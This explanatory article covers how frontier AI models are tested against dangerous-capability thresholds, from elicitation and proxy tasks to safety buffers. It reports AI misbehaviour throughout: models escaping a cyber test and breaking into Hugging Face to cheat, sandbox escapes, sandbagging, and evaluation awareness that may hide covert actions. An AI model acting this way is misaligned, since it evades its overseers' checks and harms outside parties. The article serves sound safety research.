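# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities before they reach catastrophic levels, and what the results mean for deployment

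## What does it mean for a model to be below the catastrophic threshold?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has a skill that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding someone through making a pathogen. AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests on their own models during development and before release. Outside groups also run them, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own. The companies compare the results with capability thresholds, which are skill levels they defined in advance and at which they have said they will need stronger safeguards.

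A model is below the catastrophic threshold when it falls short of a named level of dangerous capability. OpenAI first published such thresholds in December 2023, well before any model came near them, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September 2026, the company classified a model at its top cyber level for the first time. Its newest models still fall short of the top level in biology. How reassuring a below-threshold result is depends on what the threshold describes and how hard the testers tried.

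### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is a model skill that could materially help someone, or the model itself, cause large-scale harm. One example is finding an unknown flaw in a power grid's software and writing code to exploit it. Summarising a virology textbook, even very well, mostly would not count, because people can already read the textbook.

Nobody can test the real harm, so a capability evaluation uses a safer task as a stand-in. AISI, for instance, has models attack simulated company networks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of these in every uninterrupted run, with a head start that AISI had not intended to give them.

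Capability thresholds are usually defined in words. A model reaches OpenAI's top cyber threshold, "Critical", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The definition gives no numbers for "many" or "well-protected", so someone has to judge whether a model's test scores show that it has reached the threshold.

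Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the other resources they already have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example. Non-experts who used a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are not probabilities, so the success rate this implies depends on how many of the internet group succeeded. If 10% had, their odds would be 1 to 9, and 4.7 times that is 4.7 to 9, or a success rate of about 34%. If half had, the same ratio would mean about 82%. The result also covers only writing a protocol, not carrying it out. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, also in the CSIS piece,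 models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking task when given one typed instruction may solve it with a command line and twenty attempts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers, sets the standard at the effort a malicious actor might make with the model's full weights and code. That can include further training on harmful tasks, better prompts, software that lets the model act in steps, several copies working together, and any tools that help. Testers rarely know whether they have tried everything, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real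 use.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish one in five minutes. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

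### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group that included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argued that developers need two kinds of test: dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity, meaning whether it tends to use its capabilities for harm. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (for example, knowing whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (the ability to break out and keep itself running elsewhere).

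Capability and propensity are separate properties. An obedient model may help a malicious user, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. Propensity can also change quickly. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's flagship model that shared one checkpoint, or saved state of the trained model, but had different safeguards. One early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters off, rarely refused requests from a benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The whole testing period lasted under three weeks.

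Anthropic's autumn release shows a similar contrast. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the company's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Yet in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), it used files or credentials from outside in only 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5. The newer model was probably less inclined to break out, since it was hardly less able to. But it also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so the 3.1% may understate its tendency to break out.

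Thresholds concern capability. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Under that rule, refusals and filters do not move a model below a threshold. For example, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks, but both versions are in the same position relative to any capability threshold.

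While a model is below the threshold, its developer can argue that it couldn't cause the catastrophe. Once the model is above it, the developer has to argue either that the model wouldn't cause the catastrophe or that safeguards would stop it and anyone misusing it, and both are harder to establish. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. No user had asked them to do that. CSIS treats the episode as an early case of dangerous capability and misalignment occurring together.

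### How much harm counts as catastrophic?

The definitions differ by a factor of several hundred.

- Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "extreme" risks and suggested tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. They also counted severe political disruption, such as the outbreak of a war between states.
- METR, in its template, offers thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars of damage, and notes that definitions vary.
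- OpenAI, in the framework it wrote for California's and the EU's AI laws, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident.

An attack that killed 500 people would far exceed the threshold in OpenAI's legal definition but fall below the other two if deaths were the only measure. The "Critical" threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, an older, voluntary OpenAI policy. OpenAI notes that this policy may use a different definition of catastrophic risk from its legal one.

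A test yields a score on some tasks, and the threshold describes a skill, so a developer has to estimate how many deaths that skill could lead to. This means working out who would use the model, what else they would need and where they would probably fail. The field calls this threat modelling, and it involves a lot of judgement. The definition of catastrophe should still affect where the thresholds are set. Killing 50 people generally takes less skill than killing 10,000, so a developer who took the lower figure seriously would have reason to set lower capability thresholds. A model could then be below the catastrophic threshold on one definition and above it on another with the same test scores.

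### Below which threshold, for whom, and in what field

Musheno's essay for CSIS has a helpful picture of this. Imagine a gate at some height and a ladder that leads up to it. The gate is the point at which one particular harm, say the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for one particular actor. The ladder is what the actor already has: expertise, money, equipment, materials, people. AI can add some missing rungs by explaining a method, writing code or finding out why an experiment failed. What matters is the gap that remains between the top of the ladder and the gate. (The height of the gate stands for difficulty, and has nothing to do with how many people would die.)

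The risk from a model depends on who uses it as well as on what it can do. A novice can use the model to learn how a technique works but still lacks the materials, laboratory and practical skill, and so remains far below the catastrophic threshold. A well-equipped laboratory may have lacked only the advice, so the same model might take it past the threshold.

The ladder is an illustration and isn't based on measurements. It also slightly overstates how much AI helps, because any rung on a ladder gets the climber higher, while real projects have steps that nothing else can replace. Good advice about enrichment, for example, can't replace a stock of enriched uranium. This is one reason nuclear weapons figure less in these evaluations than one might expect. Much of the relevant knowledge is also classified, as OpenAI points out, which limits what a company can study.

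Developers specify in their thresholds which actors a model might help. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's middle risk tier covers people with basic technical training who want to make a known threat, while the top tier covers experts who want to develop a highly dangerous new one. The middle tier also measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, so a new model could offer a great deal of uplift over that baseline even if it offers almost none over last year's model.

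Three fields of dangerous research matter most here, and they are the three in METR's template.

1. Biological and chemical weapons. A model could help non-specialists make a known agent, or help experts make a worse one. Materials and laboratory work stand between the advice and the harm.
2. Cyberattack. A model could find valuable flaws or help to disable critical infrastructure at scale. Almost everything happens on computers, so a capable model can do far more of the work itself.
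3. AI R&D, meaning the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. If models automate it, progress could outrun the safety measures. Nobody dies of faster AI research directly. The danger lies in what it produces, and in the chance that a misaligned model corrupts the research on which later safety decisions rest.

### Where the newest models stand

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of the three fields, the third of which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and the higher CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest pair of models, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi quotes its verdicts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

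| Developer and model | Verdict as of | Thresholds reached | Thresholds not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical in cyber; High in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement | Critical in biology and chemistry; Critical in AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical in cyber; High in biology and chemistry | Critical in biology and chemistry; High in AI self-improvement |
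| Anthropic, its most capable models | October 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 |

Anthropic's row predates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in the autumn.

Whether GPT-6.2 Sol is below the threshold depends on the domain, so a single answer for the whole model would be misleading. It has reached the top level that OpenAI defines in cyber, lies between the two levels in biology, and is below both in AI self-improvement.

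The verdicts also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI was treating its three GPT-5.6 models as High in cyber and in biology and chemistry, and none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. By mid-November, it had publicly released a model that was one level higher in two of those three fields.

A model can also be neither clearly below the threshold nor clearly above it. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Twenty-five days later, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. In the meantime, OpenAI tightened its security in case Astra was above the threshold. A developer that waited for proof would have classified Astra as below the threshold on the same evidence.

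The companies made these judgments about their own products, using thresholds that they wrote and can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI R&D automation and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Outside testers don't always agree on the measurements. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological skills and no distinct jump, while Sequitur Research, according to the blogger thezvi, found large improvements. Thezvi doubts that the model deserves the Critical label in biology but isn't confident, partly because it may have detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI has begun to prepare for when a model crosses that threshold.

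This testing takes expert time and early access to models, and it carries risk, since the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test. It is an open question whether measuring dangerous capabilities in models below the catastrophic threshold is worthwhile, and whether the measurements give enough warning to act on. A model that cannot yet help much to cause a catastrophe may still be good at finding bugs, checking other models or doing alignment research. The same measurements might show when to use it for safety work, and with whom.

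## How is a model's distance from a threshold measured?

To judge how far a model is from a capability threshold, testers work out which skills a catastrophe would require, test the model on safe versions of those skills, and estimate how much of the required ability it still lacks.

### From a threat to a verdict

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) documents the procedure for a threshold called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add harm on a severe scale. Google went through roughly these steps:

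1. Write a threat scenario. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. For each one, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.
2. Find the skills the scenario requires. Google settled on four: reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden.
3. Build safe stand-ins, or proxy tasks, that need the same skills. With an outside partner, Google made 50 challenges in which the model has to capture a "flag" in a test environment. Twelve of them were hard.
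4. Elicit the model's best performance. The model could run commands and scripts, search the web and revise its plans. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough.
5. Compare the model with people. Google pitched the hard challenges at the level of an experienced security professional.
6. Judge the distance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Google then tried it on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks from start to finish, and it solved none. Google's experts concluded that the model was below the threshold.

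People must use judgement at almost every step. In two of the 11 solved challenges, for instance, the model found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. The experts read the transcripts, decided the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them.

The accuracy of the measurement also depends heavily on how closely the proxy tasks resemble the real ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes scoring how similar tasks are, and checking that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks before extending them to a dangerous one. Its example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance. Even a proxy that passed might therefore be only a rough guide.

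The problem is worse in biology, because some laboratory skills come only with practice. Google describes the link between model tests and real-world risk in this field as an open question. It tested Gemini 3 Pro and also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Human baselines can mislead too. People's scores depend on their expertise, how much time they had, whether they could look things up and whether they were paid to do well, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that relied partly on a model's inability to do certain things. The paper lists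 noisy human baselines among the unresolved weaknesses because the comparison gave the opposite result on two of five tasks.

AI R&D is a partial exception, because a developer can look at its own research as well as proxy tasks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows this on the grounds that no outsider is likely to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than Google does. The assessment of Google's own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, although models were automating some components.

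### Why failing a test can tell more than passing it

METR's template for developers sets two conditions for using a test to rule out a dangerous capability. First, an AI that can't do the task must be very likely to lack that capability. Second, the model must fail the task robustly, even when testers make a serious effort to get it to succeed.

Testing for one required skill can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm it. Suppose an attack requires writing code that exploits a known software flaw. A model that can't write such code can't carry out the attack on its own, but a model that can may still lack all the other skills it needs. Google likewise describes the knowledge tested by its multiple-choice biology questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause harm.

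Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results fit this pattern. The 12 hard challenges tested individual steps, and the model solved nearly all of them. The 13 new ones required it to chain several steps together, and it completed none of them. Failure rates compound over a chain, so a model that passes each of five independent stages 80% of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

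However, a failure only rules out capabilities that require the failed task. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that it couldn't carry out such attacks alone. But Cyber Uplift Level 1 is about how much a model helps an attacker, and a human could do the stage where the model gets stuck and leave the rest to the model. The score doesn't rule this out, so the verdict also depends on the experts' view of how much the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar worry about combining models. One might be good at ideas and another at implementation, so an attacker with both could get past an obstacle that stops each model alone.

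A proxy can also be harder than the real task, or there may be an easier way to do the damage. In either case, the model's failure on the proxy would be falsely reassuring.

### What zero successes prove

Even a perfect proxy task leaves a statistical problem. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

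*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 200 | about 1.5% |

A model that fails a challenge ten times might still succeed on one attempt in four. Google's range of 10 to 200 attempts gives weak evidence about a single challenge at the low end and fairly strong evidence at the high end.

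Whether a 10% success rate matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who can try 20 times without penalty has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure sets off an alarm or uses up a month of laboratory work, a 10% success rate is much less useful.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers gave the model a fair chance. If the model failed because a tool was broken, 200 failures are no more informative than one. More attempts at the same tasks also don't show how the model would do on other tasks. Even if Google's 13 new challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, which they probably aren't, a model that solved none of them could still solve up to about 21% of such attacks.

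### Cheap tests first

Developers can't run the most demanding tests on every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ a lot in cost:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed, mostly on automated benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). It takes days. If the new model consistently scores lower than a model already judged safe to release, that is often enough.
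- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and severe harm. For a model near a threshold, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results need following up.
- A threat simulation has people or models act out a large part of the scenario. In biology, novices might attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with and without a model. These studies take so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every release.

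A quick comparison with an older model works best far from the threshold, because even a large measurement error wouldn't change the conclusion. Close to the threshold, a small gain in score could mean real progress towards danger. Any mistake in the older model's assessment would also affect the comparison.

Bottleneck assessments often compare novices who use the model with human experts. If the novices perform well below expert level, testers conclude that the bottleneck is still in place. This assumes that people well below expert level can't do severe harm, which is plausible for engineering a new pathogen but less so for crude attacks.

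Simulations are the most direct evidence available, but they can overestimate the risk because the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to supply. They can also underestimate it if the study is too small to detect a real effect.

Some developers track a model's perplexity on scientific or technical text during training. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. A sudden improvement is a reason to test sooner. An unexpectedly poor result can be too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

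### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR has turned the idea of testing cheaply first into a full policy, with blanks for the numbers. It is meant for developers whose models are well behind the best. Such a developer can treat its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below set marks on every one of a list of general benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, mathematics and programming.
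- It scores below a "pre-hazard threshold" on every benchmark in the dangerous fields.
- It has had no special training on chemical or biological data.

If any of these fails, the developer moves on to full testing.

The pre-hazard thresholds are meant to be far below the level of human experts, because simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to dangerous skills. METR gives reference scores to help developers choose:

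| Benchmark on laboratory protocols | Human experts | Best OpenAI reference model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (multiple choice) | 79% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 57.4% |
| BioLP-Bench | 38.4% | 33% (o1) | 20% |

A cautious developer might choose 45% on the first benchmark and 15% on the second. (These figures are illustrative, not METR's.) The reference models date from 2024, so a developer adopting the template today would probably need newer benchmarks and scores.

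The developer also forecasts when it will reach these marks, using a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates scores to the computing power used in training. Say a model scores 25% on ProtocolQA, and past models have gained ten percentage points each time training compute quadrupled. If that continues, reaching the 45% mark would take two more quadruplings, or 16 times the compute. The developer updates an outside auditor on its scores and forecasts every three to six months.

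Full testing consists mainly of rule-out tests. The developer reports which tasks the model robustly can't do and which capabilities it therefore probably lacks. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the report and decide what they can rule out. Before training a larger model, the developer also has to use test results and scaling laws to argue that the next step won't cross a threshold for which it has no safeguards ready.

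The developer repeats the full tests when a model is trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. The developer also repeats the tests at least every six months, even without a bigger training run, because better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can improve a model after its main training.

METR asks developers to publish two numbers for each dangerous capability. The first is an early-warning score, below which the developer is confident that the model hasn't reached the capability threshold. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. A model that scores between the two might have the capability, so the developer needs to look more closely.

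### How large should the safety buffer be?

Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose to METR's early-warning scores. An alert threshold is a lower level that should flag a model before it or a successor could reach the capability threshold unnoticed between two assessments. It can be based on test results and expert opinion. The gap between the two thresholds is the safety buffer, and its size should depend on how fast models improve.

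Suppose that six months pass between assessments, as METR's template allows. Add about a month for the response, since METR gives a developer four weeks from the start of testing to confirm that its security is adequate before it must halt development. That makes seven months. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows over that time by a factor of

2^(7/*d*)

The alert threshold has to be lower than the capability threshold by at least this factor. The table applies it to a hypothetical capability threshold at a 40-hour time horizon, using three doubling times from the range researchers have measured.

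| Doubling time | Growth in seven months | Where the alert has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times | 20 hours |
| 4 months | about 3.4 times | about 12 hours |
| 89 days | about 5.3 times | about 7.6 hours |

With the fastest of these, a model that can do only one working day of a task at a time should already trigger the alarm for a threshold of one working week.

Testing more often allows a narrower buffer. If the capability doubles every four months, and the developer tests monthly and needs a month to respond, the capability grows by a factor of only about 1.4 in that time, so the alert could be set at 28 hours.

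The time horizon measures danger only indirectly. A model that completes week-long programming tasks may not help anyone grow a virus, and a task that takes an expert ten minutes can be dangerous. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the risk either. The calculation also assumes steady progress, but a new training method could produce a jump that uses up the whole buffer at once.

Google's framework doesn't specify the size of the buffer or the interval between assessments. Under it, Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds, which sounds like less than a factor of two. Google may test more often or move an alert threshold if progress speeds up. It can also raise an alert threshold if it judges that a model that reached it is still far from the capability threshold.

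Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a third-party record of Google's model card. Google judged that all three were still below the capability threshold.

The biology results are harder to compare because Google revised its framework between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro to focus more on expected real-world harm. The earlier model reached the alert threshold for biology, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it scored significantly higher on one of the biology benchmarks. The new measure may well be better, but the revision is part of the reason Gemini 3 Pro appears further from danger.

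By October 2026 the verdicts had become vaguer. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Thezvi quotes Google's conclusion that it cannot rule out the model "approaching" Google's thresholds for cyber and for biological uplift when safeguards are off, which doesn't specify how close the model is. He also notes that developers increasingly run a variety of tests and form an overall impression. He thinks this can work at a company with a strong safety culture but would fail completely at one that only wanted to look safe.

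### What the procedure takes for granted

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, sets out the assumptions behind this kind of testing. It lists three for judging an existing model and seven for forecasting future ones. The forecasts depend on precursor skills, which should appear before the dangerous capability does. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

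The table combines assumptions that overlap. The last column compares them with the procedure described above.

| Assumption | Can developers justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? | Can the procedure check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps for misuse of existing models, not yet for future ones; much harder if the model acts on its own | No. Nobody tests a scenario that nobody has thought of |
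| A model that fails the proxy task would fail the real one | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous models | Partly, by comparing proxies with realistic simulations |
| Testers have drawn out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous models | Partly, by trying harder and seeing whether scores rise |
| The dangerous capability requires the precursor skills | Not rigorously | Mostly in hindsight |
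| Precursor skills appear early enough for testers to catch them | No | Mostly in hindsight |
| Testers track everything that makes models better | Feasible, if developers report honestly | Yes, largely |
| Forecasts of future capabilities are accurate | Not without a track record | Yes, by comparing old forecasts with new results |

Misuse is easier to test for than harm from an autonomous model because testers can give themselves an advantage over attackers. They can fine-tune a version of the model that doesn't refuse, while the public gets only monitored access. With an autonomous model, there is no human attacker to compare against, so testers would have to find the limit of what the model can do. The model might also reach the goal by a route that no human would take and that doesn't require the skill they tested.

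Early warning depends most on how far ahead of the dangerous capability a precursor skill appears. If the skill appears just after an assessment, METR's compute rule may not require another until a model has four times the effective compute. For the warning to come in time, the dangerous capability has to need more than four times the compute, with some margin for the response. If it needs only three times as much, a developer could follow the compute rule exactly and still train a dangerous model before the warning. The six-month rule helps only if one of its assessments happens to fall in between.

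Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict how large this gap is, or even whether it exists. The precursor and the dangerous capability could both come from a third improvement and appear together. A model could also go from having few of the precursor skills to having all of them with a small increase in scale. The safety buffer calculation doesn't help here because it assumes steady growth.

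They still think developers should run the tests, since the results are informative even when the assumptions are shaky. But they object to using the results to argue that a model is safe. They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They say nobody can currently justify the assumption about the gap, so their rule, applied strictly, would stop any development of high-risk systems that relied on these tests for its safety case.

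## When can a low score be believed?

Developers usually rely on a low score when they judge a model to be below a threshold. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of computing budget, refused to answer, held back on purpose, or given a correct answer that a faulty test marked wrong. In the latter cases, it could be closer to the threshold than its score suggests.

### Too little computing time

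Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use on a task, and the cap can greatly affect the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated time horizons on narrow cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

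Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time they take a person, so a tight token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, even the models that can complete it would have failed.

The gap also seems to be widening, because newer models make better use of a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that based its safety buffer on the low-budget trend would make the buffer too small.

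AISI has still used the lower cap to compare models over time. Without it, AISI explains, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The lower cap is a sensible way to track progress, but it gives a poor estimate of the most a model can do.

Larger token budgets don't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity.

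| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
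| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied a lot between models. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, even though it was small. AISI thinks more computing time helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code. If so, a low score for written advice on laboratory work may depend less on the budget than a low score for hacking, though nobody tested that here.

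Scores also depend on feedback. Letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. A hacker finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a virus may wait days for a result.

Testers can check whether the token budget was large enough by plotting the score against the tokens used. If the score is still rising at the end, the budget was too small. All ten models that AISI ran on its narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so none of those scores showed the models' limits. A flat curve is weaker evidence that a model has reached its limit, because poor tools can also cause the score to level off.

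### Poor tools and refusals

A model that acts in steps needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites an extreme case. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

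The choice of scaffold can still make a large difference to the scores of models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-style tasks. Starace had predicted that newer models would need less help from the scaffold, but the prediction failed. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold moved the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, by 28 percentage points, compared with only 6 for GPT-5.5.

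The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software bug spoiled, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the scaffolds alone may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a developer can't assume that this source of error will go away as models improve.

Refusals are easier to deal with. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores nothing on it, even if it could do it, so testers need a version without safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that the safeguarded version should be tested too, to find out whether the protection works. They found that companies rarely reported both results, and that outside testers mostly saw only safeguarded models. Some of the models that Meta described as "without guardrails"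 still refused requests. Access has improved in at least one case. In 2026, OpenAI gave METR a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without safeguards.

This is why OpenAI treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Users can get more out of an unchanged model by building better scaffolds after release, and falling prices can make a budget of 50 million tokens routine. OpenAI therefore adds a safety margin when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

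### A model that holds back

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms to conceal what it can do. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which does not necessarily lead it to sandbag.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether testers could catch an underperforming model. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. When allowed to train the models further, it classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

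However, the experiment had much more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so it didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. A developer that only wants to measure capability can train the model first and use the higher score, without needing to know whether the model was sandbagging.

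Using a worked example to restore a sandbagging model's performance has two problems. The sandbaggers were artificial, and Taylor and colleagues warn that performance may be harder to restore in a model that decides to underperform for its own reasons. The example also had to come from the test in question, because examples from other tasks didn't work. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply a correct example of an attack that humans haven't discovered yet.

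An easier check comes from neuropsychology, where doctors sometimes need to know whether a patient is faking memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing scores about 25%. Someone who scores 5% on a long test must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a trial of this idea on small language models told to underperform. The check failed because the models tended to favour options in certain positions rather than avoid the correct ones. More capable models might behave differently, but a score that isn't well below chance doesn't show that a model was trying.

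In studies that have measured it, models rarely hold back unless instructed to. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, included a test for sandbagging. One version of OpenAI's o4-mini sandbagged in none of 600 attempts. After further training to make it more capable, it sandbagged in 14 of 600, or about 2%. In many of those cases, it had reasoned about how the test was graded.

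### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is more common, and it can increase without anyone intending it. The same study found that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run that included no safety training. The researchers separately trained o3 to avoid covert misbehaviour. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the rate at which it remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Adding such remarks to models' written reasoning, or removing them, changed the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests, and OpenAI cautioned that this could have distorted the results.

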